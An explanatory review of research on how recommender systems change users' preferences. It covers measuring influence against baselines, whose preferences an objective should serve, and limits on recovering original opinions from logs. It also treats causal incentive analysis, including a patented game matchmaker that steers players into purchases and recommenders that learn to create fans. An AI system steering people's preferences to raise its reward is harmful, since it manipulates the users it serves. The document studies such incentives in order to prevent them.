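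Measuring influence doesn't require an untouched preference either. A platform can randomly assign users to two recommenders and compare their preferences later. Both groups start with the same mix of past influences, apart from chance differences, and if the platform asks both the same question, the wording affects both. Suppose Dana's interest in running reaches 0.8 with the recommender, but would have reached 0.7 with a feed of posts from people she follows, many of them runners, and 0.5 with random recommendations. The recommender's effect on her is 0.1 relative to the feed of people she follows and 0.3 relative to random recommendations. Neither figure depends on what her interest was when she first used the recommender or on her having a stable disposition.

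Such a comparison can make a manipulative recommender look harmless if the alternative is nearly as manipulative. It also requires a clear account of what each group receives. The system would learn from the trial itself, as with the campaign in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, so switching back afterwards would not restore the platform's old policy.

No baseline is neutral. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare users with versions of themselves who could take in all the available content and had full control over how their preferences developed. Nobody can collect data on such people, so they use random recommendations instead. A random feed removes the recommender's choices, but what users see still depends on what the platform holds.

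### Whose preferences should count

Even a perfect record of a user's preferences over time would not tell designers which of them a system should serve. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this question by assuming that designers know everything about how preferences change. In their model, a person's state of mind determines how they score each action, and the system's actions can change that state of mind.

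Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. By his own judgment at the time, the first exposure is worth −100 and each later one is worth +100, so three exposures add up to +100. If the system stops, he returns to his earlier view. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. These are their consequences for a Bob who starts out disliking conspiracy theories:

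| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each moment | Shows conspiracies, if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Shows conspiracies |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Shows none |
| Natural shifts | Bob's as it would have developed without the system | Shows none |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each moment, with no influence on his preferences allowed | Shows none |
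| Myopic reward | Bob's now, counting only the next step | Shows none |
| Privileged reward | Whichever version of Bob the designers consider right | Depends on the designers |
| ParetoUD | Every version Bob could become, none of which may end up worse off than without the system | Shows none |

Initial reward is the closest of these to the reward for clicks predicted from original opinions. It does well here because Bob starts with a view that most people would want to protect. If another platform had already made him a conspiracy theorist, the same objective would keep him one, and would push him back if he recovered. Using the state at first contact therefore preserves the effects of earlier influences, including harmful ones.

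Optimizing initial reward can also lead a system to change someone's preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek badly wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and then to remain one, although by then he scores every step at −10. The change in his preferences is a side effect of giving him what he first wanted.

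Forbidding all influence would also prevent changes that people often want. Suppose a child finds piano practice as unpleasant as Bob at first finds conspiracy theories, but comes to love it after the first lesson. The scores could be the same, −100 and then +100, yet most people would approve of the lessons. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a case may not be enough to determine which preferences should count. They note that influencing users may be the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot.

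Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD as a cautious way to allow some welcome change. Under this rule, a system may influence people only if every version of them that could result would score its behaviour at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, the rule picks one that cannot be swapped for another passing policy to benefit one version without making another worse off. The rule would permit a tutor whose lessons please both the beginner and the later expert. It would forbid the piano lessons if, by the beginner's own standards, the beginner's objection outweighed everything else. Kanwal and Tran complain that the rule would often recommend doing nothing, a weakness Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge.

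Holding people to their past preferences has a cost even when those preferences were reasonable. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose values adapt to changing circumstances while a personal AI assistant pulls them toward its estimate of their past values. Suppose the values that best suit a person's circumstances move by v at each step, and the person closes a share w of the remaining gap. Let α be the strength of the assistant's pull and λ the speed at which it updates its estimate. If everyone drifts together and random variation is ignored, the person ends up trailing behind by

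v(1 + α/λ)/w.

With v at 0.01 and w at 0.1, a person without an assistant trails by 0.1. Adding an assistant with α at 0.2 and λ at 0.05 increases the gap to 0.5. If the assistant never updates its estimate, the gap keeps growing while circumstances keep moving in the same direction. Tomašev and colleagues assume this pull instead of measuring it, so the numbers illustrate the danger of an outdated baseline but not its size in practice.

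Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, would decide which changes are welcome by asking users which preferences they want to have. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gave him a taste for mushrooms would change his preference with his approval. Ashton and Franklin criticize both the reward based on original opinions and the comparison with random recommendations for ignoring such approval. They suggest that a system could warn users how a recommendation might change them and ask for consent, much as film classifications warn viewers about content.

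This handles the piano lessons better than ParetoUD does, since a child who hates practising may still want to become someone who enjoys it. But Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could change what users wish to like and then change their tastes with their consent. Asking users before the recommendations begin would prevent that, but they would have to judge a change they have not experienced. The philosopher L. A. Paul, whom Tomašev and colleagues cite, argues that some experiences transform both what people know and who they are. Someone who has never enjoyed music may be a poor judge of whether they would welcome learning to enjoy it.

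## What interaction logs can and cannot identify

Even if a platform's designers agree that x₀ means the level to which a user would return without the recommender, several values of x₀ may fit the same interaction log equally well. The opinion model of Lanzetti and colleagues is simple enough to show when this happens and which further data would distinguish between those values.

### One settled opinion, many possible origins

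Opinions and recommendations in this model run from −1 (strongly against something) to +1 (strongly in favour). Let a, b and g be the weights of the original opinion, the current opinion and the recommendation u:

xₜ₊₁ = ax₀ + bxₜ + gu, where a + b + g = 1.

If the system keeps making the same recommendation, the opinion approaches a value x* that no longer changes. Putting x* on both sides gives x* = ax₀ + bx* + gu, or (1 − b)x* = ax₀ + gu. Because 1 − b = a + g,

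x* = (ax₀ + gu)/(a + g).

The weight b affects how quickly the opinion settles, but not where. Now suppose a user has seen only favourable articles (u = 1) and has settled at 0.6. Each row of this table explains that opinion perfectly:

| Weight of the original opinion, a/(a + g) | Original opinion, x₀ |
|---|---|
| 1 (no influence) | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 (a = g) | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −1 |

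The user may always have held this opinion, or may have started out strongly opposed. A longer log, or a million more users with the same history, would make the estimate of 0.6 more precise but would not help show which row is correct.

Suppose the platform showed comparable users only unfavourable articles (u = −1), and they settled at −0.4. If the recommendations had no influence, these users would have stayed at 0.6. The row with a = g and x₀ = 0.2 gives (0.2 − 1)/2 = −0.4, which matches, and no other row fits both groups. The gap between the groups is 1.0 and equals 2g/(a + g), so the recommendations have half the weight. The midpoint between the groups is 0.1 and equals ax₀/(a + g), so x₀ is 0.2.

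A single user could provide both observations if the platform switched from favourable to unfavourable articles. With a = g = 0.4 and b = 0.2, the opinion would fall from 0.6 to −0.2, then to −0.36, and eventually settle at −0.4. The analyst could calculate x₀ without any record from before the first recommendation.

This calculation works only because the model assumes that the original opinion always continues to influence the user. If a were zero, a log that began after opinions had settled would contain no information about x₀. The calculation recovers the level to which a user returns. For Dana, who joined the video platform with a sore knee, that would be her usual 0.4, not the 0.2 of her first week.

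*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* adds optional clicks to this model. In its version, the opinion of a user who gradually stops clicking returns to x₀. Designers want to measure this opinion, but by then the log no longer contains any clicks from which to measure it.

### Exposure that follows preference

The comparison between the two groups assumed that they started with the same opinions. A working recommender makes this unlikely, because it shows favourable articles to people it predicts will agree with them. Suppose recommendations have no influence, and the platform shows favourable articles to users whose opinions are already 0.6 and unfavourable articles to users whose opinions are already −0.4. The log would contain the same two numbers as before, so the calculation would give everyone an original opinion of 0.2 and attribute the whole difference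 to the recommender.

Random assignment removes this error, but contact between users can introduce another. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* applies the weight b to the opinions of a user's friends. If each user has equally many friends in both groups, the groups' opinions in the example settle at 0.5 and −0.3 because each group moves the other's opinions toward the middle. The calculation then gives the recommendations a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5.

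### Exposure that nobody recorded

The calculation also needs u, the record of what the platform showed each user. Researchers outside a platform can often collect what users did but not what they were shown, and without that record they could not distinguish Anna from Carla.

Guidotti, Donabauer and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recognizing Social Media Recommenders Under Absent Recommendations*, try to infer what users were shown when the logs don't record it. They list several recommenders that a platform might be using and simulate what each would have shown. For each candidate, they train a neural network to predict users' next actions from their past actions and the simulated recommendations. They then pick the candidate whose network best predicts held-out actions.

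They tested this on DBLP, a database of computer science publications, by predicting which researchers would write papers together. They generated artificial co-authorships with a known recommender and checked whether the method could identify it. When the hidden recommender was LightGCN, a standard collaborative filtering method, the average prediction error was 0.090 assuming LightGCN, 0.145 assuming NAIS, another collaborative filtering method, and 0.477 assuming that everyone saw the most popular papers. The method therefore picked the right candidate. But the errors for LightGCN and NAIS varied across the five test splits by about 0.06 and 0.09, at least as much as the gap between their averages, so telling similar recommenders apart may be difficult.

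The list of candidates also included the correct recommender. It would not include a commercial platform's recommender, because outsiders don't know how that recommender works. Guidotti and colleagues say only that hidden recommenders can be "partially inferred" from interaction data.

Generating the artificial data required a model of how users behave independently of the recommender that influenced the real records, which is much the same problem as finding x₀. In *Why am I seeing this?*, an earlier version of the work, Guidotti, Patania and colleagues (2025) explain that ideally they would average over every plausible recommender. That would take too much computation, so they built artificial recommendations from what each researcher did next, with some noise added. This "hindsight" recommender has an unfair advantage because it uses future behaviour, and in some tests it predicted behaviour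 better than the recommender that had generated the data. It may also exaggerate influence, because it makes whatever people did next look like something the system had suggested.

### Preferences that move during measurement

Even with random assignment and complete exposure records, an analyst can miscalculate x₀ by making the wrong assumption about how articles change preferences. In the version of the model with optional clicks, an article influences only users who click on it. Suppose users click on every favourable article but on only half of the unfavourable ones. With the same weights as before, the two groups settle at 0.6 and about −0.13. An analyst who assumed that every article shown influences the user would calculate x₀ as 0.37 instead of 0.2.

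The error can be much larger. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent preferences and items as arrows of length 1. A user's rating of an item is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. After the system recommends item q, the preference changes according to

xₜ₊₁ ∝ xₜ + s(xₜ · q)q,

where xₜ · q is the rating and s sets the size of the step. The new arrow is then rescaled to length 1. Users move toward items they like and away from items they dislike, so the act of collecting a rating changes the preference behind the next one.

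If the system keeps recommending one item to a user who likes it, each exposure divides the tangent of the angle between them by 1 + s. With s at 0.1, four users would develop as follows:

| Angle from the item at the start | First rating | Rating after 50 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 80° | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 89° | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 91° | −0.02 | −0.90 |

An analyst with only the later ratings would misjudge both pairs of users, because the first two had very different tastes and became indistinguishable, while the last two were almost identical and became opposites.

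The comparison between groups that identified the recommender's influence in the weighted-average model fails here. Recommending an item q has the same effect as recommending its exact opposite, −q, because a user who dislikes −q moves away from it, toward q. Two comparable groups, one shown q and the other −q, would therefore reach the same preference. An analyst using the weighted-average model would conclude that recommendations had no influence, although they might have moved everyone's preferences by nearly 80°.

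Dean and Morgenstern prove that ratings can still determine the initial preference if the items shown cover every dimension of taste, the analyst knows each item's position along those dimensions and the rule by which preferences change, and the ratings contain no noise. A model with 50 dimensions therefore needs at least 50 suitably different items. Even then the guarantee is only local, so a very different starting preference might produce the same ratings, though a slightly different one would not. They leave estimation from noisy ratings to future work.

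A platform that wants high ratings has little reason to show such a range of items. In this model, anything a user likes even slightly becomes a favourite with repetition. The platform only has to find out whether the user likes or dislikes an item. If the user likes it, the platform can recommend it forever with little loss in ratings. Its log would then cover very few dimensions of taste.

### Undoing feedback in a table of ratings

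Sinha and colleagues work with much less data than any of these comparisons require. They have one table of ratings, with no dates or exposure records, so their assumptions about the recommender have to fill the gap. As an equation, the assumed feedback is

observed ratings = true ratings + H ∘ (observed ratings × S).

Here S measures how similar the items are, and H marks which recommendations each user followed and agreed with (∘ means multiplying entry by entry). Sinha and colleagues consider H essentially unknowable without interviewing the users, so they replace it with a constant α between 0 and 1, roughly the chance that a user accepts a recommendation.

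They also centre each user's ratings around that user's average and put all items on the same scale. Their assumption that feedback barely changes those averages and scales lets them calculate S from the true ratings. If R stands for a table of adjusted ratings, the whole history of feedback becomes

R_obs = R_true(I + αS + α²S² + …) = R_true(I − αS)⁻¹, with S = R_trueᵀR_true.

Each term in the sum is another round of feedback, and the sum is finite if the rounds shrink fast enough.

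Singular value decomposition splits a table like this into separate patterns of taste, such as a tendency for the same people to like all the science fiction films. It gives each pattern a strength σ. Under the assumed recommender, feedback leaves the patterns themselves alone and changes only their strengths:

σ_obs = σ_true/(1 − ασ_true²).

With α at 1, feedback raises a weak pattern from 0.1 to 0.101 but a strong one from 0.8 to 2.22. Solving the equation for the true strength gives

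σ_true = (√(1 + 4ασ_obs²) − 1)/(2ασ_obs).

The method applies this to every pattern and reassembles the table, which yields the true ratings up to an overall scale.

The result depends on α, which the ratings don't determine. An observed strength of 2.22 implies a true strength of 0.8 if α is 1, 1.03 if α is 0.5, and 2.22 if there was no feedback. For the real data, Sinha and colleagues set α to 1 because that value separated ratings of recommended items from the rest most sharply. The method also keeps the patterns fixed, so it can describe a recommender that exaggerates existing tastes, but not one that gives users a taste unrelated to any they had.

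They tested the method on twelve real datasets. The score below is the share of ratings in which it detected an effect of the recommender or of similar feedback:

| Data | Score |
|---|---|
| Jester, joke ratings collected without a recommender (two sets) | 4–5% |
| MusicLab, a music experiment, with download counts hidden | 11% |
| MusicLab, with download counts visible | 15% |
| Fine Foods reviews | 12% |
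| Beer and wine reviews (three sets) | 15–22% |
| Netflix | 27% |
| MovieLens (three sets) | 28–38% |

The scores are in the right order where the researchers knew the answer. Jester scores lowest, and music listeners who could see what others had downloaded score higher than those who could not. But the listeners who could not see this still score 11%, so the 12% for Fine Foods is hard to distinguish from no feedback.

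The high scores for beer and wine surprised Sinha and colleagues, who suggest that features such as alcohol content affect many people's ratings in the same way. If so, the method counts a shared taste as the influence of a recommender. The same doubt applies to Indian films on Netflix, which tended to score high. Sinha and colleagues think immigrants may have used the recommender to find films from home, but the same pattern could appear if immigrants looked for those films themselves. The results for television are more convincing. In 31 of 40 popular shows, the first season scored higher than the second, as one would expect if people find a show through recommendations and then continue on their own.

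None of the real datasets includes the ratings that users would have given without feedback, so these tests can't show whether the recovered ratings are accurate. Sinha and colleagues call the true ratings a "convenient fiction", meaning an idealized table that helps them compare the strength of feedback in different systems. The table can be useful for that comparison without being accurate for any individual, but a reward based on original preferences needs a good estimate for each user or group.

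### Preference entanglement

The trouble with choosing α is an instance of a more general result. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) divides each user's preferences into a stable part and a part that changes with circumstances the log does not record. It calls two models observationally equivalent if, given any user's recorded traits, both assign the same probability to every pattern of clicks.

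Suppose a user's stable liking for restaurants is 3 and an unrecorded weekend mood adds 2, so the restaurant score is 3 on weekdays and 5 at weekends. A second model could define the stable preference as the whole score. Both models predict identical clicks, but in the second, the supposedly stable preference changes between weekdays and weekends. Wang and colleagues call this ambiguity "preference entanglement" and prove that it persists at every sample size.

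Clicks can also provably identify the changing part of users' preferences under extra conditions. Users' recorded traits must vary enough to shift the hidden circumstances in many independent ways. For example, if the circumstances have three dimensions, and each follows a bell curve whose mean and spread both depend on users' traits, the analyst needs at least seven suitably different sets of traits. The analyst must also choose the right family of probability distributions and the right kind of equation for how circumstances affect preferences. Different preferences must lead to different item scores, and the clicks must be enough to work out those scores.

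Even if all of this holds, the analyst recovers the changing part only up to the order and scale of its dimensions, and the scales may be stretched unevenly. This would show that part of Boris's taste varies with circumstances, but not that it rose from 0.2 to 0.8.

In tests on one synthetic and two real datasets, the method ranked items better than thirteen alternatives when users' traits, the day of the week or the region changed. Better rankings don't confirm that it split real preferences correctly, because nobody knows the correct split.

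In this setting, preferences vary with things like weekends and regions, and recommendations don't change them. The impossibility result carries over easily to a recommender that does change its users, since the same algebra works if we replace the weekend mood with the effect of past exposure. The conditions for recovery are harder to transfer. They rely on varied traits, which would correspond to varied exposure. But a recommender bases exposure on clicks, so the preferences the analyst wants to estimate would partly determine how exposure varies.

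### Ranges and abstention

An analyst who can't determine x₀ exactly may still be able to find a range for it, an approach statisticians call partial identification. In the weighted-average model, the user who settled at 0.6 after seeing favourable articles cannot have started above 0.6. If outside evidence shows that original opinions keep at least half the weight, x₀ lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and the user was in favour from the start. If the evidence shows only that they keep at least 30%, the range extends down to −0.33, and the analyst should not say which side the user started on.

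*Auditing Multi-Proxy Explanations of Web User Preferences* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) develops rules for when to decline to answer. It studies explanations of preferences, such as how much a customer's average spending contributes to the conclusion that the customer likes jazz. Nobody observes the preference itself, so the paper uses several proxies, including purchases, ratings and profiles written by language models, any of which may be biased. The median of the proxies is correct if more than half of them are correct, but no method can guarantee the right answer if half or more may be wrong in arbitrary ways.

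Suppose three proxies estimate a contribution at 0.30, 0.34 and −0.50, and the analyst knows that at least two are within 0.05 of the true value. The true value must lie between 0.29 and 0.35, so it is positive. If the analyst knows only that at least one proxy is that accurate, the true value may also lie between −0.55 and −0.45, so its sign is undetermined and the method abstains. If no value satisfies the assumptions, at least one assumption is wrong.

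Zhang and colleagues applied this method to 1,000 Amazon customers who had reviewed CDs and vinyl records. They used three proxies, one based on behaviour and two that were profiles written by different language models. Even assuming all three were sound, the method gave no answer in 98.5% to 99.5% of cases, depending on the genre. When they allowed for one bad proxy, it gave no answer in at least 99.8%. The few answers it did give were also unreliable. For rock music, 22 of the 34 answers that the researchers could check disagreed with a model of the customers' later ratings, although that model was weak.

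The majority condition matters for anyone comparing preferences before and after exposure, though their study doesn't make that comparison. An analyst might estimate Boris's original interest in cycling from his cluster's average, from matrix factorization and from a language model's description of him. If all three estimates rely on clicks that followed months of cycling videos, all three may be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement would be weak evidence about x₀. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about their two language models, which used the same purchase histories.

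### Effects along some paths but not others

Randomized experiments can provide the varied exposure that ordinary logs lack. But they can't provide everything needed for the path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues, because those objectives exclude clicks gained by changing the user's preferences.

*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows when controlled experiments are enough to estimate such an effect. Experiments are not enough if the action influences a variable that then affects the outcome in two ways, only one of which the analyst wants to count. In a recommender, that variable can be whether the user comes back the next day. Users who come back have more opportunities to click, which should count. They also see more posts, which may change their preferences, and clicks caused by those changes should not count.

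Suppose a platform can show 100 users either post A, the default, or post B. After either post, 50 users come back the next day. Everyone who comes back becomes a cycling fan. Users click once if they have come back and are fans, and otherwise don't click. An experiment therefore finds 50 clicks for each post. Evaluating B under the path-specific objective requires the number of clicks that would occur if the same users came back as after B, but everyone had the preferences they would have had after A.

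| Who comes back | Clicks after A | Clicks after B | Clicks that the objective should count for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 50 users after either post | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After B, the 50 users who would have stayed away after A | 50 | 50 | 0 |

In the second case, nobody who comes back after B would have become a fan after A, so the objective counts no clicks. The experiment gives the same results in both cases, because no user can see only A and only B on the same day. Paying people to come back wouldn't help distinguish the cases, since they would become fans and click in either one.

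The problem does not arise when the post affects preferences and clicks in a single step. The analyst can then measure preferences after A, measure how often users with each preference click on B, and combine the two. This still assumes that no hidden factor affects both preferences and clicks. Over several steps, almost anything that happens to the user can affect both later preferences and clicks.

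Farquhar and colleagues point out that further assumptions can supply the missing information. One is that a user's response to A provides no information about the same user's response to B. Under that assumption, half of the 50 users who come back after B would also have come back after A, and the objective would count 25 clicks. Programmers can make the assumption true in a simulation, but it is probably false of real people, because someone who comes back after one post is more likely to come back after another.

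*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) instead redefines path-specific effects as the results of interventions on different variables. This can make their meaning clearer, but the general method covers only effects that are already identifiable, and it would not show whether the same 50 users come back.

Sometimes a range is good enough. If 90 of the 100 users come back after each post, at least 80 would come back after both, so the objective should count between 80 and 90 clicks for B. If only 50 come back after each post, the range is 0 to 50.

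## Whether an accurate model of original opinions would prevent manipulation

Even a platform that knew every user's original opinions (x₀) exactly would still have to predict clicks, which also depend on what users know, how they feel and what they have just watched. Recommendations can change all of these, so designers have to decide which of them the prediction should hold at their original values. A wrong choice can bring back the incentive to manipulate users that the redesigned reward was meant to remove.

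### Swords and maces

Many mobile games make money by selling equipment to players. A US patent application published in 2016 describes choosing opponents to encourage these purchases. For example, the system could match a newcomer with a stronger player who carries an expensive weapon. The newcomer loses, attributes the loss to the weapon and buys one.

To remove the system's incentive to change the player's ranking of the weapons, designers could reward it for the spending that a model predicts from the ranking before the match, just as the redesigned recommender is rewarded for predicted clicks. But the match also changes the player's knowledge of how to play, and the model uses the player's current knowledge.

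In one version of the game, a plain longsword costs $2 and a flaming sword costs $10. The two work equally well, and newcomers know this at first. Losing to either one teaches a newcomer how to use a sword, but losing to the flaming sword also convinces the newcomer that it is better.

| Opponent's weapon | K after the match | R after the match | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword skills | Equally good | $2 |
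| Flaming sword | Sword skills | Flaming sword better | $10 |

To score the second opponent, the redesigned system must predict how much a player spends who has sword skills but still ranks the weapons equally. Players who faced the longsword fit that description, and they spend $2. The design therefore works, because the system gains nothing from the flaming sword.

In another version of the example, a $10 mace replaces the flaming sword. The mace is also as good as the longsword, but players handle it differently, so someone who loses to a mace starts to learn how to use one.

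| Opponent's weapon | K after the match | R after the match | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword skills | Equally good | $2 |
| Mace | Mace skills | Mace better | $10 |

This time the system has to predict how much a player would spend if they had mace skills but ranked the weapons equally, and the data contain no such player. The player would spend $2 if people buy the weapon they rank higher, and the cheaper one when they rank both equally, but $10 if people buy the weapon they have learned to use. Both explanations fit every recorded purchase. A model that has learned the second one will lead the system to choose the mace opponent, and players will overrate the mace as they did before the redesign.

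The model could also learn a mixture of the two. Let r be 1 if the player ranks the mace higher and k be 1 if the player has mace skills, with both otherwise 0:

spending = 2 + 8[wr + (1 − w)k].

Because r and k are always equal in the data, every value of w fits. The redesign sets r to 0, so the predicted spending after a mace opponent is 2 + 8(1 − w). A model that attributes half of the extra spending to the ranking has w = 0.5 and predicts $6. For any w below 1, predicted spending is higher after a mace opponent than after a longsword opponent, so the design works only if the model attributes all the extra spending to the ranking.

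K can stand in for R because the two have mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If half the players face each opponent, the mutual information is zero in the flaming sword version, where K never varies. In the mace version it is one bit, so anyone who knows K can work out R.

More data would help if some players' skills and rankings didn't follow the usual pattern, but those players may be unusual in other ways. An artist might lose to a mace without noticing which weapon is stronger, then buy the mace because it looks good. If only artists supply the missing combination of skill and ranking, the model will predict $10 for everyone, and the system will choose every player's opponents based on how artists shop. An experiment would be more reliable. The company could teach randomly chosen newcomers to use a mace without making them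 lose to one, as long as the lesson didn't change their rankings.

Even a perfectly accurate model might not solve the problem, because people who have practised with a mace have a good reason to buy one. If skill accounts for part of the extra spending, the correct value of w is below 1. The system will then keep choosing mace opponents, and players' rankings will keep changing along with their skills.

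The same thing can happen with videos. After watching 40 cycling videos, Boris likes cycling more and knows much more about bicycles. Suppose the click model uses his original preference of 0.2 together with his viewing history. If nearly everyone with a history like his clicks on cycling videos 80% of the time, the model can predict 0.8 from the history alone, and his original preference will make little difference. Designers could leave the history out, but then the model would not account for which videos he had already seen. Carey and colleagues had warned about proxies like this viewing history when they proposed the redesigned reward.

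### Holding knowledge fixed as well

Everitt and colleagues exclude side effects from their definition of an instrumental control incentive, and they do not claim that removing an incentive removes influence. Every optimal policy may change a variable in the same way even when there is no incentive to control it. The path criterion therefore still holds in the mace version. The system has no incentive to control R because no arrow runs from R to predicted spending, but it has an incentive to control K, and R changes whenever K does.

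This defends the theorem but offers players little protection. The system always chooses the opponent that causes the change in rankings. Anyone watching the matches would see the same behaviour from a system trying to change the rankings.

Another reply is to redraw the diagram to show K. The original was compatible with K, since one arrow from the choice of opponent to spending can stand for any number of variables in between. Once K has its own node, linked to R, designers can predict spending from the player's original skills as well as the original ranking. Neither depends on the opponent, so the model now predicts $2 in both rows of the table and the system no longer prefers the mace.

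But the opponent can still affect spending in other ways. An opponent who wins might take all the player's possessions, and the player would then have to buy replacements. If these cost $5, the system will choose a thief over an honest opponent. Designers could hold possessions fixed too, and then any other influence on spending they find. Each addition removes one of the system's ways of increasing spending, including ways that nobody minds. If designers eventually covered them all, the choice of opponent would not affect the reward, and choosing at random would work just as well.

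A recommender would have a similar drawback. Suppose someone has finished a beginner's guitar course on a video platform and is ready for harder lessons. If the click model assumes this person still has their original level of knowledge, it scores an advanced lesson by its appeal to a beginner, and the system keeps offering the basics. If the model uses their current knowledge, it may also include whatever enthusiasm the course created.

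Designers therefore have to choose what to hold fixed, and causal theory does not make that choice for them. Farquhar and colleagues list two parts of this problem as limitations of path-specific objectives: it is unclear how to divide a real situation into variables, and deciding which variables are delicate is a complicated ethical question. In their news simulation, they could declare users' interests delicate and users' loyalty robust because the program stored the two separately. A real reader's loyalty to a news site is probably closely tied to their interests.

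### Where the click model came from

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises a different problem, about how designers obtained the click model. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their simplest example of an agent is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and ice makes the mouse slip in the wrong direction 25% of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse has time to learn this, it will try to go left instead.

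An ordinary causal diagram cannot show this kind of adaptation. Kenton and colleagues therefore use mechanised graphs, which *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) also describes. In these graphs, each variable has a second node for the rule that determines its value. An arrow from one rule to another means that changing the first rule would change the second. In the mouse's graph, an arrow runs from the rule for placing the cheese to the mouse's rule for choosing a direction.

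We need to know whether the redesigned recommender's policy would change if people reacted to posts differently. We can check this with the panda example. Suppose the platform once offered the series of five panda links to 100 users. As before, 40 became fans and clicked all five, and the other 60 left at the first link without clicking. The log contains 260 offers and 200 clicks, a click rate of 77%. If reading about pandas had no effect on people, each offer would have had a 40% chance of a click, and the click rate for the whole log would have been about 40%. Cat links get 50% in either case.

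| Data used to fit the click model | Panda rate if posts create fans | Panda rate if posts change nobody | What the system shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| All panda links | 77% | 40% | Pandas if posts create fans, otherwise cats |
| First links only | 40% | 40% | Cats in both cases |

When designers fit the model to all the links, the effect of posts on people changes the model, and the model changes the policy. Kenton and colleagues draw this as a path from the rule for influenced opinions to the rule for predicted clicks, and then to the recommender's policy. The original diagram has arrows only between variables, so it does not show this path. They conclude that a recommender built this way can be described as influencing people in a goal-directed way, even though the path criterion finds no incentive to change opinions.

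Freezing the click model after fitting it to all the links would not help, because the frozen model may still depend on how people reacted to the posts in its training data. Kenton and colleagues make a similar argument about thermostats. If a heater started to cool the room, an existing thermostat would not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this. A thermostat is therefore an agent only if we include the process that created it.

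Kenton and colleagues state that designers can trust an incentive analysis based on an ordinary diagram only if no rule in the diagram, apart from the agents' own decision rules, depends on another rule. Causal researchers often assume something close to this. For instance, altitude affects temperature through the same physical law in every country, however high or low each country lies. But the assumption often fails when agents helped produce the data, as a recommender does by choosing much of what appears in a click log.

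A separately obtained click model can remove the problematic arrow. If designers fit it only to reactions to first posts, as in the second row of the table, the model does not change when the effect of posts on later opinions changes. The model still depends on the original opinions of the people who supplied the data. A strict reading of the condition may rule out this dependence too, but the recommender cannot exploit it, because posts cannot change opinions that people held before they saw any. This solution also helps with the mace problem if the model takes no current information about the user as an input. The drawback is that showing each user only one post provides less data and allows less personalization.

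Kenton and colleagues accept that Everitt and colleagues probably had a separately obtained model in mind. They object that the diagram looks the same however designers obtain the model, so two readers can reach opposite conclusions about safety. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) uses mechanised graphs to look for changes to a game that break a chosen dependency. In its job-market example, fixing the worker's decision removes the employer's incentive to consider the worker's policy.

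A diagram can also mislead by leaving out an agent. In a common design called actor-critic, one component chooses actions and another predicts the reward each will bring. Kenton and colleagues show that if a modeller treats only the predictor as an agent, the path criterion indicates no incentive to influence the world or the reward, although the system as a whole clearly tries to influence both. Their method identifies two agents, but the definition of an instrumental control incentive applies only to diagrams with one agent. If a recommender uses one component to predict clicks and another to choose posts, analysing the predictor alone could make the whole system look harmless.

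Adaptation does not prove manipulation, however. If a certain kind of post began to radicalize people, a recommender that is penalized for changing preferences would stop showing it. That recommender would be adapting to how posts influence people in order to avoid influencing them. Kenton and colleagues' test can show that a policy depends on people's reactions, but designers would still have to find out how it responds to those reactions.

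### Influence without an incentive

Suppose designers hold the right variables fixed and obtain the click model separately. The recommender's choices then don't depend on how posts would change users' opinions. But the recommender can only choose among the posts it has, and if all of them change people's opinions about something, users' opinions will change whichever posts it chooses.

Carroll and colleagues, in their paper on changing reward functions, use a broader definition that covers such cases. They say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it makes a person's preferences develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. The definition applies whether or not the system gains anything from the difference.

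In the panda example, we again assume that panda posts create fans and cat posts change nobody's preferences. The two definitions give different answers when the first panda link is popular enough for the redesigned system to choose it.

| Reward | Chance of a click on the first panda link | Posts shown | Instrumental control incentive on opinions | Incentive for influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
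| Actual clicks | 40% | Pandas | Yes | Yes |
| Clicks predicted from original opinions | 40% | Cats | No | No |
| Clicks predicted from original opinions | 60% | Pandas | No | Yes |

The difference between the first row and the last matters to designers because only the first system would give up some clicks at the start to create panda fans. A user might not care, since both systems turn readers into fans.

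Indifference can also remove a reason to treat users well. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that can show clickbait, which gets more clicks at first but leads users to distrust its recommendations. Systems that plan further ahead can account for this loss of trust, and avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons.

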